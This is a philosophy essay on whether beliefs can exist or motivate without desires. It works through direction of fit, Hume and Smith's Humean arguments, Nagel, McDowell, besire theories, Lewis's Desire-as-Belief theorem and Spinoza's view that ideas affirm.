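# Whether Representation Can Be Motivationally Neutral: Belief, Desire and the Nature of Thought

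## What does it mean to call a representation motivationally neutral?

A mental representation, such as a belief about tomorrow's weather, is a state of mind that stands for something. To call a representation motivationally neutral is to claim, roughly, that having it leaves open what its owner wants and will do. Philosophers of mind have long disputed this claim. Some treat thought and motivation as separable parts of a mind, while others hold that thinking about anything at all requires wanting something or being ready to act.

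Suppose two neighbours read on Friday evening that heavy rain is forecast for all of Saturday. One is a cyclist, who cancels her ride and stays at home. The other is a kayaker who has waited weeks for the river to rise, and he packs the car. They share a belief but act differently because they want different things. If each had wanted what the other wanted, their plans would have been reversed. So the belief does not seem to motivate either of them by itself. It still affects what they do, since without it the cyclist would have set out and the kayaker would have slept in. It connects what each of them wants with an act that will serve that desire, and on the natural reading the desire supplies the motivation.

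That reading may well be right, but the case supports less than it appears to. Both neighbours have desires, and presumably they looked up the forecast because they wanted to know what it was. Nobody in the story believes it will rain but has no desires at all, and the story gives no reason to think such a person is possible.

### Belief, desire and direction of fit

A representation is a state that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect, or fulfilled or unfulfilled. Desires count because they can be fulfilled, and a wish for rain represents rain just as a belief in rain does. A belief takes something to be the case and is mistaken if it is not, while a desire favours an outcome. Philosophers use "desire" more broadly than everyday English does. It can cover anything from thirst to a considered preference, and PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes that it often refers to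 motivating states in general. In this broad sense, someone who dreads the dentist and goes anyway has a desire to go.

The usual way of telling the two apart goes back to a story in section 32 of Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might match word for word. If the shopper has "butter" on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the word on his list would hardly correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and he can correct it by changing the word.

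Later philosophers took the story to illustrate a general difference in *direction of fit*. A belief is like the detective's record, which should change to match the world, while a desire is like the shopper's list, which the world has to change to match. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, gives John Searle most of the credit for popularising the idea in the philosophy of mind. The distinction makes neutrality look attractive because the word "butter" is the same on both lists and only its role differs. But the detective also has a purpose in keeping his record, since he is following the man to find something out.

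### Five claims under one name

*Inertness* is the claim that a belief never motivates by itself, without a desire. Law's *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* describes this view as pretty standard in the philosophy of mind and extends it to knowledge and every other cognitive state. The view is also called Humean, after David Hume, and Michael Smith is its most prominent contemporary defender. Inertness allows beliefs to affect what people do in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) retells Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and who, out of nerves, then serves in just that way. The belief helps to produce the fault, but he does not want to double-fault. Inertness has substance only if the desire is a distinct state from the belief. If "desire" simply meant "whatever motivates",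 any belief that moved someone would count as a desire by definition.

*Independence* is the claim that any set of beliefs can go with any set of desires. Two historians might agree on every fact about the sack of a city, while one hopes that nothing like it happens again and the other would gladly have taken part. Independence concerns only which combinations are possible. Most people who believe that their hand is on a hot stove want to move it, but this is compatible with independence as long as someone could believe it without wanting to move their hand. Theories on which desiring something is the same as believing it good are a more serious threat. If one of those theories is true, two people who shared all their beliefs, including their beliefs about what is good, could not differ in their desires.

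A *desire-free mind* would represent or understand things but have no desires at all. An example would be an onlooker rooted to a hillside that registers every change in the weather and doesn't mind any of them. Whether this description is coherent depends partly on what a desire is. In the Stanford article's example, Nora wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, she finds the thought of tea pleasant, her thoughts keep turning to it, and tea seems to her like a good idea. Theorists disagree about which of these is essential to desire. On the most widely held theory, it is the disposition to act. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, call the more general view that desires are motivational states the main dogma of the field.

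The action-based theory implies that an onlooker with no disposition to act has no desires, which seems too quick. Galen Strawson imagines creatures that could never act but feel pleasure or displeasure at what happens. They would seem to want the things that please them. A defender of the theory can reply that they would act if they could. Milligan objects in *Whimsical Desires* that if conditions this generous can trigger a disposition, anyone with any desire counts as disposed to act. Timothy Schroeder identifies desire with the use of representations to drive learning from reward, so even something that cannot move or feel could want things. The fact that the onlooker on the hillside stays put is therefore not enough to show that it wants nothing. We would also have to know that it feels neither pleasure nor displeasure at what happens and, if Schroeder is right, that it does not learn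 from reward.

*Desire-free thinking* is the claim that the activities of attending, inferring and inquiring can all go on without any desire driving them. Someone who smells smoke and at once thinks of fire has drawn an inference, apparently without wanting to. By contrast, someone who spends an evening working out why the household accounts do not balance keeps going because she wants the answer. Desires plainly steer attention a good deal. A fan who wants her team to win notices news of the game and people talking about it. It is an open question whether anything would steer attention if there were no desires.

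*Use-free content* is the claim that what a state represents does not depend on how the state is used or what its owner wants. Take a villager's belief that there is water in the well. On one use-free account, the belief is about water because water has regularly caused beliefs of that kind, and it would be about water even if it had never guided anyone in drinking or washing. Opponents hold that the belief is about water, rather than a glint at the bottom of a shaft, because it guides such activities.

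### How the claims come apart

Even if a belief never moves anyone by itself, it does not follow that a mind could have beliefs without desires. A rudder never drives a boat forward, but it is a rudder only because of its place in something that moves through water. Similarly, it might be true both that beliefs are inert in every creature that has them and that no creature could have beliefs without some desires, perhaps because steering a creature towards what it wants is part of what makes a state a belief.

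Neither inertness nor independence implies the other. Perhaps nobody could believe that they were in agony without wanting it to stop. Independence would then be false, even if only the desire motivated them, as inertness requires. Conversely, if the belief that one has made a promise could move a person to keep it without help from any desire, inertness would be false. Independence could still be true, because people with that belief might want anything at all, including to break the promise.

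If "any set of desires" includes the empty set, independence entails that someone could have beliefs without having any desires, so anyone who thinks this is impossible must reject independence. This doesn't follow if the set must have at least one member.

A mind without desires might not think at all. It could hold accurate representations without ever inferring anything new, much as someone in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. Some human thinking could also happen without desire playing a part, even though human beings have many desires. Taken at face value, the smoke example supports only this claim about human thinking.

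A representation's content can also depend on use without its owner wanting anything. A fuel gauge with its needle on E represents an empty tank because of how designers and drivers use it, but the gauge has no desires. So a person can deny that there is content without use and still believe in representations whose owner has no desires, provided that the use can be someone else's. It is less clear that a mind could get its content from someone else's use, as a gauge does.

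### Wanting to know

In everyday speech, a neutral person is one with no stake in the outcome, such as a referee or a juror. That is a much weaker condition than having no desires. A coroner may not care whether a stranger died of a stroke or a heart attack, and may still stay late to find out. She is neutral between the answers, but she has an *epistemic desire*, a desire to know or understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives wanting to drink water and desiring to know what has happened to an old friend as familiar examples of desire. Both count on the broad definition of desire, because each favours an outcome.

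The distinction between wanting to know and wanting the world to be a certain way is not perfectly sharp. A coroner may have no preference about what the cause of death turns out to be, but she wants to know it, and her knowing it is itself a way for the world to be. Wanting to know also gives her further wants, such as a working laboratory or another hour before the funeral. The disinterested inquirer is therefore poor evidence that thinking can occur without desire, let alone that a whole mind can lack it. She would be good evidence only if her inquiry continued after the wish to know was removed as well.

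### The trouble with direction of fit

All five claims assume that we can tell a belief from a desire. Direction of fit makes the difference intuitive, but philosophers have had little success in turning it into a definition. The phrase can be read causally, as describing what does change when a state of mind and the world don't match, or normatively, as describing what should change.

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) contains the best-known causal version. Roughly, a person's belief that the door is shut tends to disappear when they have a perception with the content that the door is not shut. A desire that the door be shut tends to survive the same perception and to dispose the person to close the door. Sobel and Copp's *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001) offers counterexamples involving both beliefs and desires. An experienced driver who sees what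 looks like a puddle ahead on a hot day has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Some desires also disappear in the way the account expects beliefs to, as when a fair-weather fan wants the 49ers, an American football team, to win but stops wanting this once they start losing.

The obvious fix is to replace the perception with a belief that the door is not shut. This handles the driver, who does not believe in the puddle, but it defines belief in terms of belief. Requiring only that the person take the perception as evidence has the same problem, because taking something as evidence means believing something about it. These objections seem to defeat the definition but not the distinction between belief and desire. Sobel and Copp allow that beliefs and desires may differ across a range of causal roles, and Frost reports that Smith himself recommends, in a footnote, speaking directly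 about patterns of dispositions.

The normative reading sounds right for beliefs, since a false belief ought to be revised to fit the facts, but it sounds odd for desires. There is no moral sense in which the world ought to change to suit someone's desire to murder out of curiosity, and Frost calls it petulant to complain that last year's jeans ought to fit. Frost thinks people apply the normative reading to desires because they misread Anscombe, who wrote about intentions and orders. Her shopper intends to buy butter, or has instructions to, and so can make a mistake in carrying this out, whereas someone who never acts on an unwelcome urge has made no mistake.

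Sobel and Copp also argue that a belief ought to answer to evidence because it takes something to be true, so the "ought" cannot be what makes it a belief. This objection is less conclusive than their charge of circularity, since rules do make some things what they are, such as chess moves, and *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) defends a normative account after raising objections to Smith's. Direction of fit can still serve as shorthand for a kind of state, but the shorthand alone cannot establish that a belief cannot motivate, or that no single state could both describe how things are and direct action.

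## Can a belief move anyone to act without a desire?

The classic argument that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire is Hume's. It predates talk of directions of fit by two centuries and does not depend on it. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739-40), Hume tried to prove that reason alone can never move the will or oppose a passion. By "reason" he meant the faculty that judges truth and falsehood. His "passions" include desires as well as emotions such as anger and fear.

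Hume argues by elimination, dividing reasoning into two kinds. The first deals with abstract relations, as in arithmetic, and nobody acts on arithmetic alone. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will settle it. The second deals with causes and effects. We use it to work out how to satisfy a desire we already have, which usually comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain. Someone who learns that an open gate lets sheep into a field will walk on if they don't care about the gate, the sheep or the field. Hume adds that if reason cannot push a person towards anything, it cannot hold them back either, because only an opposing push could do that. So what people call a struggle between reason and passion must be a struggle between passions.

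This is convincing for the beliefs it covers. But Hume's list leaves out reasoning about what is good and about what people owe each other. If people have true or false beliefs on such matters, he has not shown that those beliefs cannot motivate by themselves. This omission matters because most philosophers who deny that beliefs are motivationally inert have had these beliefs in mind.

An obvious objection to Hume is that people often act without feeling any desire, as when someone pays a bill on time. Hume replies that some desires, such as kindness to children and the general appetite for good, are calm. They cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason, and we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. He may be right, but anyone can posit a calm desire behind any action, so a Humean needs independent grounds for thinking that a desire must be there.

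On Hume's account, beliefs can start and stop desires. He writes that aversion arises from the prospect of pain, and that his longing for a fruit ceases once someone convinces him that it tastes bad. In *Pure Cognitivism and Beyond*, Tanyi (2013) notes that some philosophers add a further Humean thesis, that beliefs alone never produce a motivating desire, but that many Humeans reject it. Beliefs could be inert, in the sense that they cannot move anyone without a desire, and still produce the desires that do.

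### Smith's argument from goals

Hume also held that a passion represents nothing. When he is angry, he says, his anger no more refers to anything else than his being over five feet tall does. Few Humeans would now accept this, since people are angry at someone and about something. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, offers an argument that lets desires have contents. It also covers every belief, including beliefs about value. It has three premises:

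1. Having a motivating reason to do something involves having a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit.
3. A state that the world must fit is a desire.

It follows that nobody has a motivating reason without a desire. On Smith's full account, a motivating reason consists of a desire for some end and a belief that the act would serve it.

The first premise is plausible for anything people do on purpose. It also explains why Stampe's nervous tennis player, who does not aim to double-fault, is no counterexample to inertness. Critics object to the word "reason". A driver asked why she braked will mention the child in the road, not her state of mind. Finlay, in *Motivation to the Means*, thinks that Smith wrongly identifies a person's reason with the state that moves them, when a reason moves someone by seeming to count in favour of acting. Hume may not belong in this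 debate. *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'* (2009) argues that he rejects the assumption that a theory of motivation is about the reasons for which people act. But a Humean can give up the word "reason" without losing much, because the child would not have been the driver's reason for braking if she had been indifferent to hitting the child.

The other two premises are harder to assess together. The second is very plausible if "must fit" is read causally, so that a person with a goal is disposed to change the world until it matches the goal. But on that reading, the same state could also be responsive to evidence, as a belief is. The third premise excludes this only if it means that a state that disposes someone to act this way is a desire *and not a belief*, which the opponents deny. If it means only that the state counts as a desire in the broad sense, it is true but does not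 settle the dispute.

The broad sense of desire handles one common objection. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* reports the objection that many people do not want to get out of bed in the morning or do chores, but do so anyway. A Humean can reply that these people, like the reluctant dental patient, still have a desire in the broad sense. But a belief about one's duty might then count as a desire too. Philip Pettit complained in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith's paper neither brings out the central issue between the two sides nor settles it in the Humeans' favour. That seems fair, because Smith has a good argument that action requires a desire, but not that the desire must be distinct from a belief. In 2024, Smith was still convinced that Hume was right about the nature of motivation.

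Tanyi separates three claims that a Humean has to hold, each of which has opponents: that a motive consists of a desire and a belief about means, that both states are real, and that either can exist without the other.

### Nagel's coin in the slot

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepts that whoever acts for a reason wants, in some sense, to do what they do. But he distinguishes desires that simply come over us, such as thirst, from *motivated* desires, which we have because of reasons we recognise. Suppose a woman buys a heavy coat in July because she will be in Norway in January. We can say she wants to be warm then. On Nagel's view, this may be true merely because the thought of January moved her to buy the coat, in which case the desire results from her motivation and does not help explain it.

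A Humean will say that she already had a calm desire for her own future comfort. To show that this does more than redescribe the purchase, the Humean needs other signs of the desire, and there may well be some. Perhaps she also checks the heating in her hotel, feels relieved when the coat fits, and would pay more for a better one. These signs suggest a lasting state that explains several things at once, which answers the charge that the desire is only a way of talking. They don't refute Nagel, who can say that recognising the reason explains them all.

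Nagel's second argument starts from a desire that nobody disputes. A thirsty man puts a coin in a vending machine. Thirst alone does not move people to put coins in slots, so he must also understand money and machines. Nagel says we still need an account of how this understanding combines with the thirst to produce the action. The fact that human beings happen to work this way is not enough, because they might have worked differently, so that thirst and the same belief moved them to push coins through a letterbox. That would look like a compulsion, whereas using the machine makes sense. Nagel concludes that the ordinary case involves more than a causal link between two states. Christine Korsgaard adds that we can imagine a being that works out the means to its ends and is not moved to take them. Both philosophers think the missing element is reason itself, responding to a requirement to take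 the means.

Finlay replies that no extra step is needed between wanting an end and being motivated towards the means. On his view, wanting a drink is already being motivated to get one, and this motivation is mental activity aimed at bringing the end about. So a person who really wants the drink must be motivated towards whatever they believe will get it. He finds a precedent in Hume, who says that the love of gain "must necessarily" change direction when reflection shows that restraint brings more gain. Smith, by Finlay's account, concedes a good deal to the rationalists. Smith thinks that a new desire for the means moves the agent, but that practical reason has to produce it because the desire for the end cannot do so by itself.

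Finlay's answer may overstate how reliably desire motivates. A person might want to pass an exam, know that she has to revise, and feel no pull towards her books. Finlay would have to say that the pull is too weak to notice, or that she wants to pass less than she thinks. But even if Nagel is right about his vending machine case, it does not count against inertness. Without his thirst, the man's understanding of vending machines would give him no reason to use one. At most, the example shows that desire and belief cannot motivate action without a rational capacity. To refute inertness, Nagel has to show that this capacity can work without any prior desire, and for that he has to rely on cases like the coat.

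Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that only beliefs motivate us. He agrees that anyone who acts has a desire, but says that to desire something is just to be motivated. Since being motivated is what we are trying to explain, something else must explain it, and he thinks beliefs do. Tanyi objects that even if every desire involved motivation, the two need not be identical, since a desire might bring motivation about. He also borrows a counterexample from Daniel Friedrich, in which Harry wants Paula to fall in love with him without his doing anything to make it happen. Any attempt to pursue this would defeat it, so Harry seems to have a desire but no motivation to act on it.

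Dancy could say that Harry *would* act if, impossibly, there were a way to do so, and that his frustration shows this. But Harry need not feel frustrated, since he imposed the restriction himself. If the case works, desire is not the same as being motivated, and Dancy's argument that only beliefs motivate fails.

### The virtuous person and the listless one

John McDowell disagreed in papers of 1978 and 1979, arguing that a virtuous person's way of seeing a situation can be enough to explain why she acts. Suppose two people hear that a neighbour has just lost her husband, and one of them, a virtuous person, takes her some soup. On his view, we may add that the visitor wanted to help, but we say so because the situation as she saw it moved her. The other person, who stays at home, does not see quite the same thing, even if he would agree with all the same sentences about it.

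Humeans usually reply with a case in which someone does seem to see the same thing. Last week the woman took soup to her neighbour. This week she is listless, perhaps from exhaustion or depression. She remembers the visit, knows how lonely the neighbour is and still judges that it would be good to go, yet she has no motivation to do so. If her motivation has gone but her view of the situation has not changed, something besides that view, most obviously a desire, must have helped move her last week.

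McDowell could insist that her view must have changed, because the neighbour's grief no longer strikes her as calling for anything. That may describe how listlessness feels, but it risks making his claim trivial. If seeing the situation clearly includes being moved by it, then everyone who sees it clearly is moved by definition. He needs evidence that her view has changed other than the fact that she stays at home. There may sometimes be such evidence, perhaps in the details she no longer notices, but it is hard to believe that there must always be a difference of this kind.

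A better reply is to accept that her judgement is the same but deny that what she has lost is a desire. A match must be dry to light, but striking it is what lights it. Similarly, a belief might be able to move people by itself and still fail to do so in depression. Bromwich worries that if a moral belief motivates only under the right conditions, motivation seems to depend on something outside the belief. But the condition need not be a desire. Listlessness can block desires too. The woman might badly want to see her sister and still not manage to pick up the phone. So her staying at home does not show whether she has lost a desire or the ability to act on what she thinks and wants.

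The listless person refutes the claim that judging an act good is always enough to move someone. She is also good evidence for independence in the case of beliefs about value, because her desires seem to have changed while those beliefs stayed the same. She is much weaker evidence for inertness, which requires that no belief ever moves anyone unaided, even people who are well.

### States that are both belief and desire

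Another way to oppose Hume is to deny that the belief and the desire are two separate states. J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire" in 1986 for a single state that is both belief-like and desire-like. *The Many Faces of Besire Theory* (Edwards 2011) explains the appeal of besires with four claims that David Brink showed to be jointly inconsistent: moral judgements express beliefs, they entail motivation, motivation involves a desire, and no belief has a necessary connection with any desire. Someone who believes in besires can keep the first three claims by rejecting the fourth. On this view, the judgement that I ought to help motivates me because it is also a desire to help.

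A besire has to be a single state. As Edwards reports, Nick Zangwill insists that it is not a belief plus a desire, each of which could occur without the other. A Humean can accept that beliefs and desires often occur together.

One objection is that besires are incoherent because a besire would have to fit the world and also have the world fit it, so contrary evidence would make it both disappear and persist. This objection works only if both roles have the same content, and in a besire they would differ. The state would be belief-like towards the claim that helping is right and desire-like towards my helping. Evidence that I have not yet helped would leave it in place, while evidence that helping does harm would remove it.

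The listless person is more of a problem. She still judges that she ought to visit, and if she no longer wants to, she has the judgement without the desire. A defender of besires can say that she has exchanged a besire for an ordinary belief with the same content. But then besires and beliefs must be hard to tell apart by introspection, and a Humean will find it simpler to suppose that she kept a belief and lost a desire. This argument appeals to simplicity, and it leaves open whether some other judgements might be besires.

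Alex Gregory argues, in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), that a desire to do something *is* a belief that there is a reason to do it. This lets him agree with Smith that all motivation requires desire, while denying that desires are distinct from beliefs. On his view, some beliefs motivate without the help of any other state because they are themselves desires. If he is right, Inertness is false, because it requires the desire to be a separate state.

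The listless woman, who believes there is reason to visit but does not want to, is a natural objection to Gregory. He can reply that she does want to visit, but her listlessness stops this desire from moving her. She might insist that she has no wish to go, and it seems wrong to correct her. But we sometimes learn from others that we want things, so her report is not decisive. A thirsty dog may be a more serious difficulty, because it wants water but probably has no beliefs about reasons, unless such beliefs are far less sophisticated than they sound.

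People may also desire things they don't judge to be good in any way. Velleman, in *The Guise of the Good*, questions the assumption that anyone who acts intentionally must see some value in what they are after. Someone in a rage might want to smash a plate without seeing anything good about smashing it. Gregory could answer that the person expects some relief, which is a reason of a sort.

Pearce (2016) argues in *A Pure Representationalist Account of Belief and Desire* that belief and desire differ in what they represent, and that desires represent things as rewarding. This fits dogs better, since a dog can presumably represent water as rewarding without having the concept of a reason. But we can still ask Hume's question of why representing something as rewarding should move a creature, unless being moved by what it represents as rewarding is part of how the creature works. If it is, the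 explanation seems to rely partly on the functional role that Pearce wanted to do without.

### Lewis's theorem

David Lewis thought he could use mathematics to refute one anti-Humean thesis, that a rational person desires a thing exactly as much as they believe it to be good. In "Desire as Belief" (1988) and a 1996 sequel, he tests this thesis against Bayesian decision theory, which describes a rational person by two functions, C and V. C gives their credence in each proposition, a degree of belief from 0 to 1. V gives the desirability of each proposition, roughly how welcome the news of its truth would be. We can rescale V to run from 0 to 1 as well.

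Let A be the proposition that the council will build a footbridge, and let G be the proposition that its doing so is good. The thesis, which Lewis calls *Desire-as-Belief*, is that V(A) = C(G) for every rational credence function. It must therefore survive whatever a resident learns. Suppose she learns that A is true. Her credence in G becomes C(G | A), which is her earlier credence in G on the supposition of A. By the thesis, that is now also how much she desires A. Lewis assumes that learning A makes no difference to V(A). Putting these together gives:

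C(G) = V(A) = V(A) after learning A = C(G | A)

So A and G must be probabilistically independent, which means that supposing A makes G neither more nor less likely. They must also remain independent after anything else she might learn, but they cannot. Imagine she starts with four equally likely cases, and an official who knows the facts tells her only that A and G are not both false.

| Case | Credence before | Credence after |
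|---|---|---|
| A true, G true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A true, G false | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A false, G true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A false, G false | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the news, her credence in G is 1/2, and it is also 1/2 given A. The news removes the last case. G is true in two of the three that remain, so her credence in G is now 2/3. A is also true in two of the three, but G is true in only one of those two, so her credence in G given A is still 1/2. The thesis now requires her to want the bridge to degree 2/3. If she then learned that the council will build it, she would have to want it to degree 1/2, although by assumption learning this leaves her desire unchanged.

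The result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Whenever A and G are independent and neither is certainly true or certainly false, learning that at least one of them is true raises the credence in G but leaves the credence in G given A unchanged. Loosening the thesis a little doesn't help, because the two sides can differ so much that even near-equality or proportionality fails, as Hájek and Pettit point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004). Lewis's first proof used a more general rule for uncertain evidence and reached the same result with harder algebra. Arló Costa, Collins and Levi give a further proof in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995), whose title names the remaining options.

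### Where the theorem can fail

Lewis has to assume that rational people update by conditionalising, as the resident did, and that a thing is either good or not, with no degrees of goodness. He also has to assume that the proposition G stays the same whatever the resident believes or wants, and that learning A doesn't change V(A). Later writers call this last assumption *Invariance*.

Huw Price replied in 1989 that the thesis equates desire with the wrong credence. A person deciding how much to want the bridge should ask how likely it is to be good *if the council builds it*, so the right formula is V(A) = C(G | A). This gives 1/2 both before and after the official's news, and the contradiction disappears. Lewis answered, in effect, that such a person has one fixed desire, for the good, and uses her beliefs to estimate how far A would satisfy it. That looks much like Hume's picture, in which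 belief guides a desire. If nobody could lack the desire for the good, independence would be false, but inertness could still be true.

The restriction to two levels is also implausible because someone can be certain that a biscuit would be slightly good without wanting it as much as anything in the world. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that rational desire matches *expected* goodness, which weighs each possible degree of goodness by its probability. This proposal is consistent with decision theory, and Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept it. If he is right, the proposal can't decide between them.

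In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) argue against the assumption that learning A leaves V(A) unchanged. They argue that it conflicts with Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which Lewis himself was using. In that theory, as a 2015 draft of their paper explains, desirability measures the value of news. A tautology such as "the council will build the bridge or it won't" is never news, so its value stays fixed, by convention at 0. But its value is also the average of V(A) and V(not-A), weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that at even odds the bridge has a value of 4 and no bridge has a value of −4. If the probability of the bridge rises to 0.9 and the gap between the two values stays at 8, the bridge's value has to fall to 0.8. At a probability of 0.99, it is 0.08. As the resident becomes certain that the bridge will be built, the value of that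 news to her falls to 0.

The charge of inconsistency is less damaging than it sounds. According to *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, Jeffrey and another leading decision theorist, James Joyce, accept a claim that implies Invariance. Whether Invariance is plausible depends largely on what V is supposed to measure. News of the bridge loses its value once she knows about it, but she may still think the bridge makes the village better off by just as much. Dropping Invariance would not save the simple thesis anyway, because Stefánsson and Bradley's refutation of every version with only two levels of goodness does not use it. Versions with many levels survive, provided that the contents of propositions about value are not fixed.

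Hájek and Pettit rely on the same proviso. Suppose that "good" is partly about the speaker's own state of mind, as "nearby" is partly about where the speaker is. Then the resident's belief that the bridge is good has a new content after the official's news, and her credence in it need not be 2/3. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. He objected that for almost any degree of desire we can find *some* proposition that she believes to the same degree, but this gives us no reason to identify it with the proposition that the bridge is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that the reply works even if it is easy, and that several serious theories of value make goodness relative in this way. They are right that this escapes the theorem, but it is an odd way to defeat Hume if the belief continues to match the desire only because it is partly about what she wants.

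Byrne and Hájek's *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) strengthens one of Lewis's results, then offers three replies for an opponent of Hume. The opponent could adopt a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about. They could say that the theorem applies only to impossibly idealised agents. Or they could deny that decision theory can express their view at all. The first reply may not work, because versions of Lewis's argument still succeed on some formulations of causal decision theory. Lewis himself accepted causal decision theory as an account of which acts to choose, but he thought that evidential decision theory gave an adequate measure of how desirable a state of affairs is. Campbell's *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (2017) makes the bolder claim that an essential assumption of the argument is false by principles to which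 Lewis was committed.

The third escape in Byrne and Hájek seems the most important. McDowell never claimed that the strength of a desire equals a credence, and that equation need not hold for besires or for the beliefs about reasons in Gregory's account. Someone can be sure that a reason is weak, in which case her credence is high but her desire may be weak. Lewis's theorem also concerns what is rational, while inertness and independence concern what is possible. Stefánsson and Bradley quote Smith's remark that Humeans can allow that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to go together. A person who violated that requirement would be irrational but could still exist, which is enough for independence. Lewis refutes a precise and rather simple way of identifying desire with belief about the good, but not the more careful ways.

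Inertness is therefore supported but not proven. It is very plausible for beliefs about numbers, causes and vending machines. For beliefs about what is good or required, there are rival views that the case of the listless person makes harder to defend but doesn't refute. Independence has stronger support, because she seems to keep her judgements while her desires change. But she still has desires, if only to be left alone, and so do the thirsty man and the woman with the coat, so none of these arguments settles whether something could have beliefs and no desires at all. Hume gives one reason to doubt that such a creature would do much thinking. He says that it can never concern us to know that one thing causes another if we are indifferent to both. If he is right, a creature indifferent to everything would have no motive to find anything out.

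## Can thought be free of the will? Answers from Spinoza to Schopenhauer

Hume's indifferent creature would have no motive to find anything out, but it might still have thoughts. Some philosophers deny that it could, because they think thought involves some kind of willing from the start. They include the German idealists Fichte, Hegel and Schopenhauer, who held that the world, at least as we know it, depends on the mind. If will is part of what the mind contributes to that world, nothing could know a world without willing. Spinoza was not an idealist in this sense, but he had argued more than a century earlier that will and intellect are the same thing. The four mean different things by "will", and what their arguments show depends largely on which meaning they use.

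### Spinoza on ideas that affirm

Spinoza was arguing against Descartes, who explained judgement as the work of two faculties. The intellect supplies an idea, and the will then affirms it, denies it or withholds assent. On this view, an idea involves no assent until the will gives it, and people fall into error because the will can affirm ideas that the intellect has not properly understood.

In Part 2 of the *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza argues that to have an idea is already to affirm something, with no separate act of assent. He says that people who miss this treat ideas as "mute pictures on a panel". Van Cauter (2022), in *No Mute Picture*, argues that Spinoza aimed this phrase at Thomas Hobbes and others who took ideas to be images. Readers often take the target to be Descartes, but, as Van Cauter notes, Descartes himself had insisted that ideas are not images.

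Spinoza's proof uses the idea of a triangle and the affirmation that its angles add up to two right angles. Nobody can affirm this without the idea of a triangle. Conversely, he says, the idea must involve the affirmation, so the affirmation belongs to the idea's essence and adds nothing to it. He claims to have picked the example at random and concludes that the result holds for every idea. Both steps are doubtful. A child can tell triangles from squares for years before she learns anything about their angles, though Spinoza could reply that her idea is incomplete until then. The example is also unusual, because the sum of the angles follows from what a triangle is, unlike the claim that there is a triangle on the blackboard.

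Spinoza has a better argument in his reply to an objection. Suppose a child imagines a winged horse and perceives nothing else. She has no reason to doubt the horse, so she takes it to be there, as people do in dreams. Adults can think of a winged horse without believing in it, but only because they have other ideas that exclude its existence or they notice that their idea of it is inadequate. Spinoza thinks that suspending judgement consists in noticing this inadequacy and is not a free act of will. So acceptance comes first, and doubt requires a further thought. This is plausible for perception and vivid imagination, but less so for supposition. A detective who supposes, for the sake of argument, that the butler did it seems to choose to suppose this and never seems to believe it.

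Even if Spinoza is right about the child and the detective, he has not yet shown anything about desire, since he says that by "will" he means a faculty of affirming and denying, "and not desire". When he concludes that will and intellect are the same, he means that believing is not an extra act on top of having an idea, and a Humean could accept that.

### Affirming and striving

In Part 3, Spinoza claims that each thing strives, as far as it can, to persevere in its being, and he calls this striving "will" when it relates only to the mind. Here "will" sounds much more like wanting. Either he changed the meaning of the word within a few pages or he thought that affirming and striving were the same thing.

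Steinberg (2023) defends the second reading in *The Affirmative Mind*. For Spinoza, the mind is the idea of a body, and its most basic striving is to affirm that this body exists. Other ideas can support or weaken that affirmation. Someone who wants a chocolate bar tends to keep affirming that the bar exists, because doing so supports the mind's affirmation of its own body. A desire is therefore a belief-like state that guides the person's later thinking.

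Martin Lin objected that readings of this kind confuse two meanings of "affirm". As Steinberg reports, Lin points out that someone can affirm that a coffee cup exists without any tendency to protect it, and can protect a child who is not yet born without affirming that the child exists now. Steinberg replies that seventeenth-century writers used "affirm" for judging and for forming propositions, so Spinoza is unlikely to have meant "protect". On this reading, desires have the same direction of fit as beliefs, although Steinberg allows that they also have something like the opposite direction.

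One objection is that hungry people could then satisfy themselves by thinking about bread. Steinberg answers that a hungry woman strives to represent herself as actually eating the bread, and to do that she often has to affirm earlier steps, such as kneading the dough and letting it rise. This explains why an idle daydream wouldn't satisfy her. But most hungry people want real bread, and on this account a sufficiently convincing hallucination would apparently still give her what she wants.

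Even on Steinberg's reading, not every belief is a desire. Every idea expresses the mind's striving, but desires arise only from emotions, which involve a change in the body's power. A woman's belief that there is a cup on the table could express her striving without being a desire for anything. Spinoza also attributes striving to "each thing", including stones, so striving cannot be enough for desire unless stones favour some outcomes over others. Steinberg's *Two Puzzles Concerning Spinoza's Conception of Belief* adds that, for Spinoza, some ideas, including certain fictions, can move a person who does not believe them.

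### The desire to understand

Part 4 of the *Ethics* is closer to Hume. Spinoza writes that true knowledge of good and evil can restrain an emotion only in so far as it is itself an emotion, not by being true. Hume would have agreed that only a passion can oppose a passion. But he thought reason had no force of its own, whereas Lin describes reason in Spinoza as a motivating force that competes with the passions.

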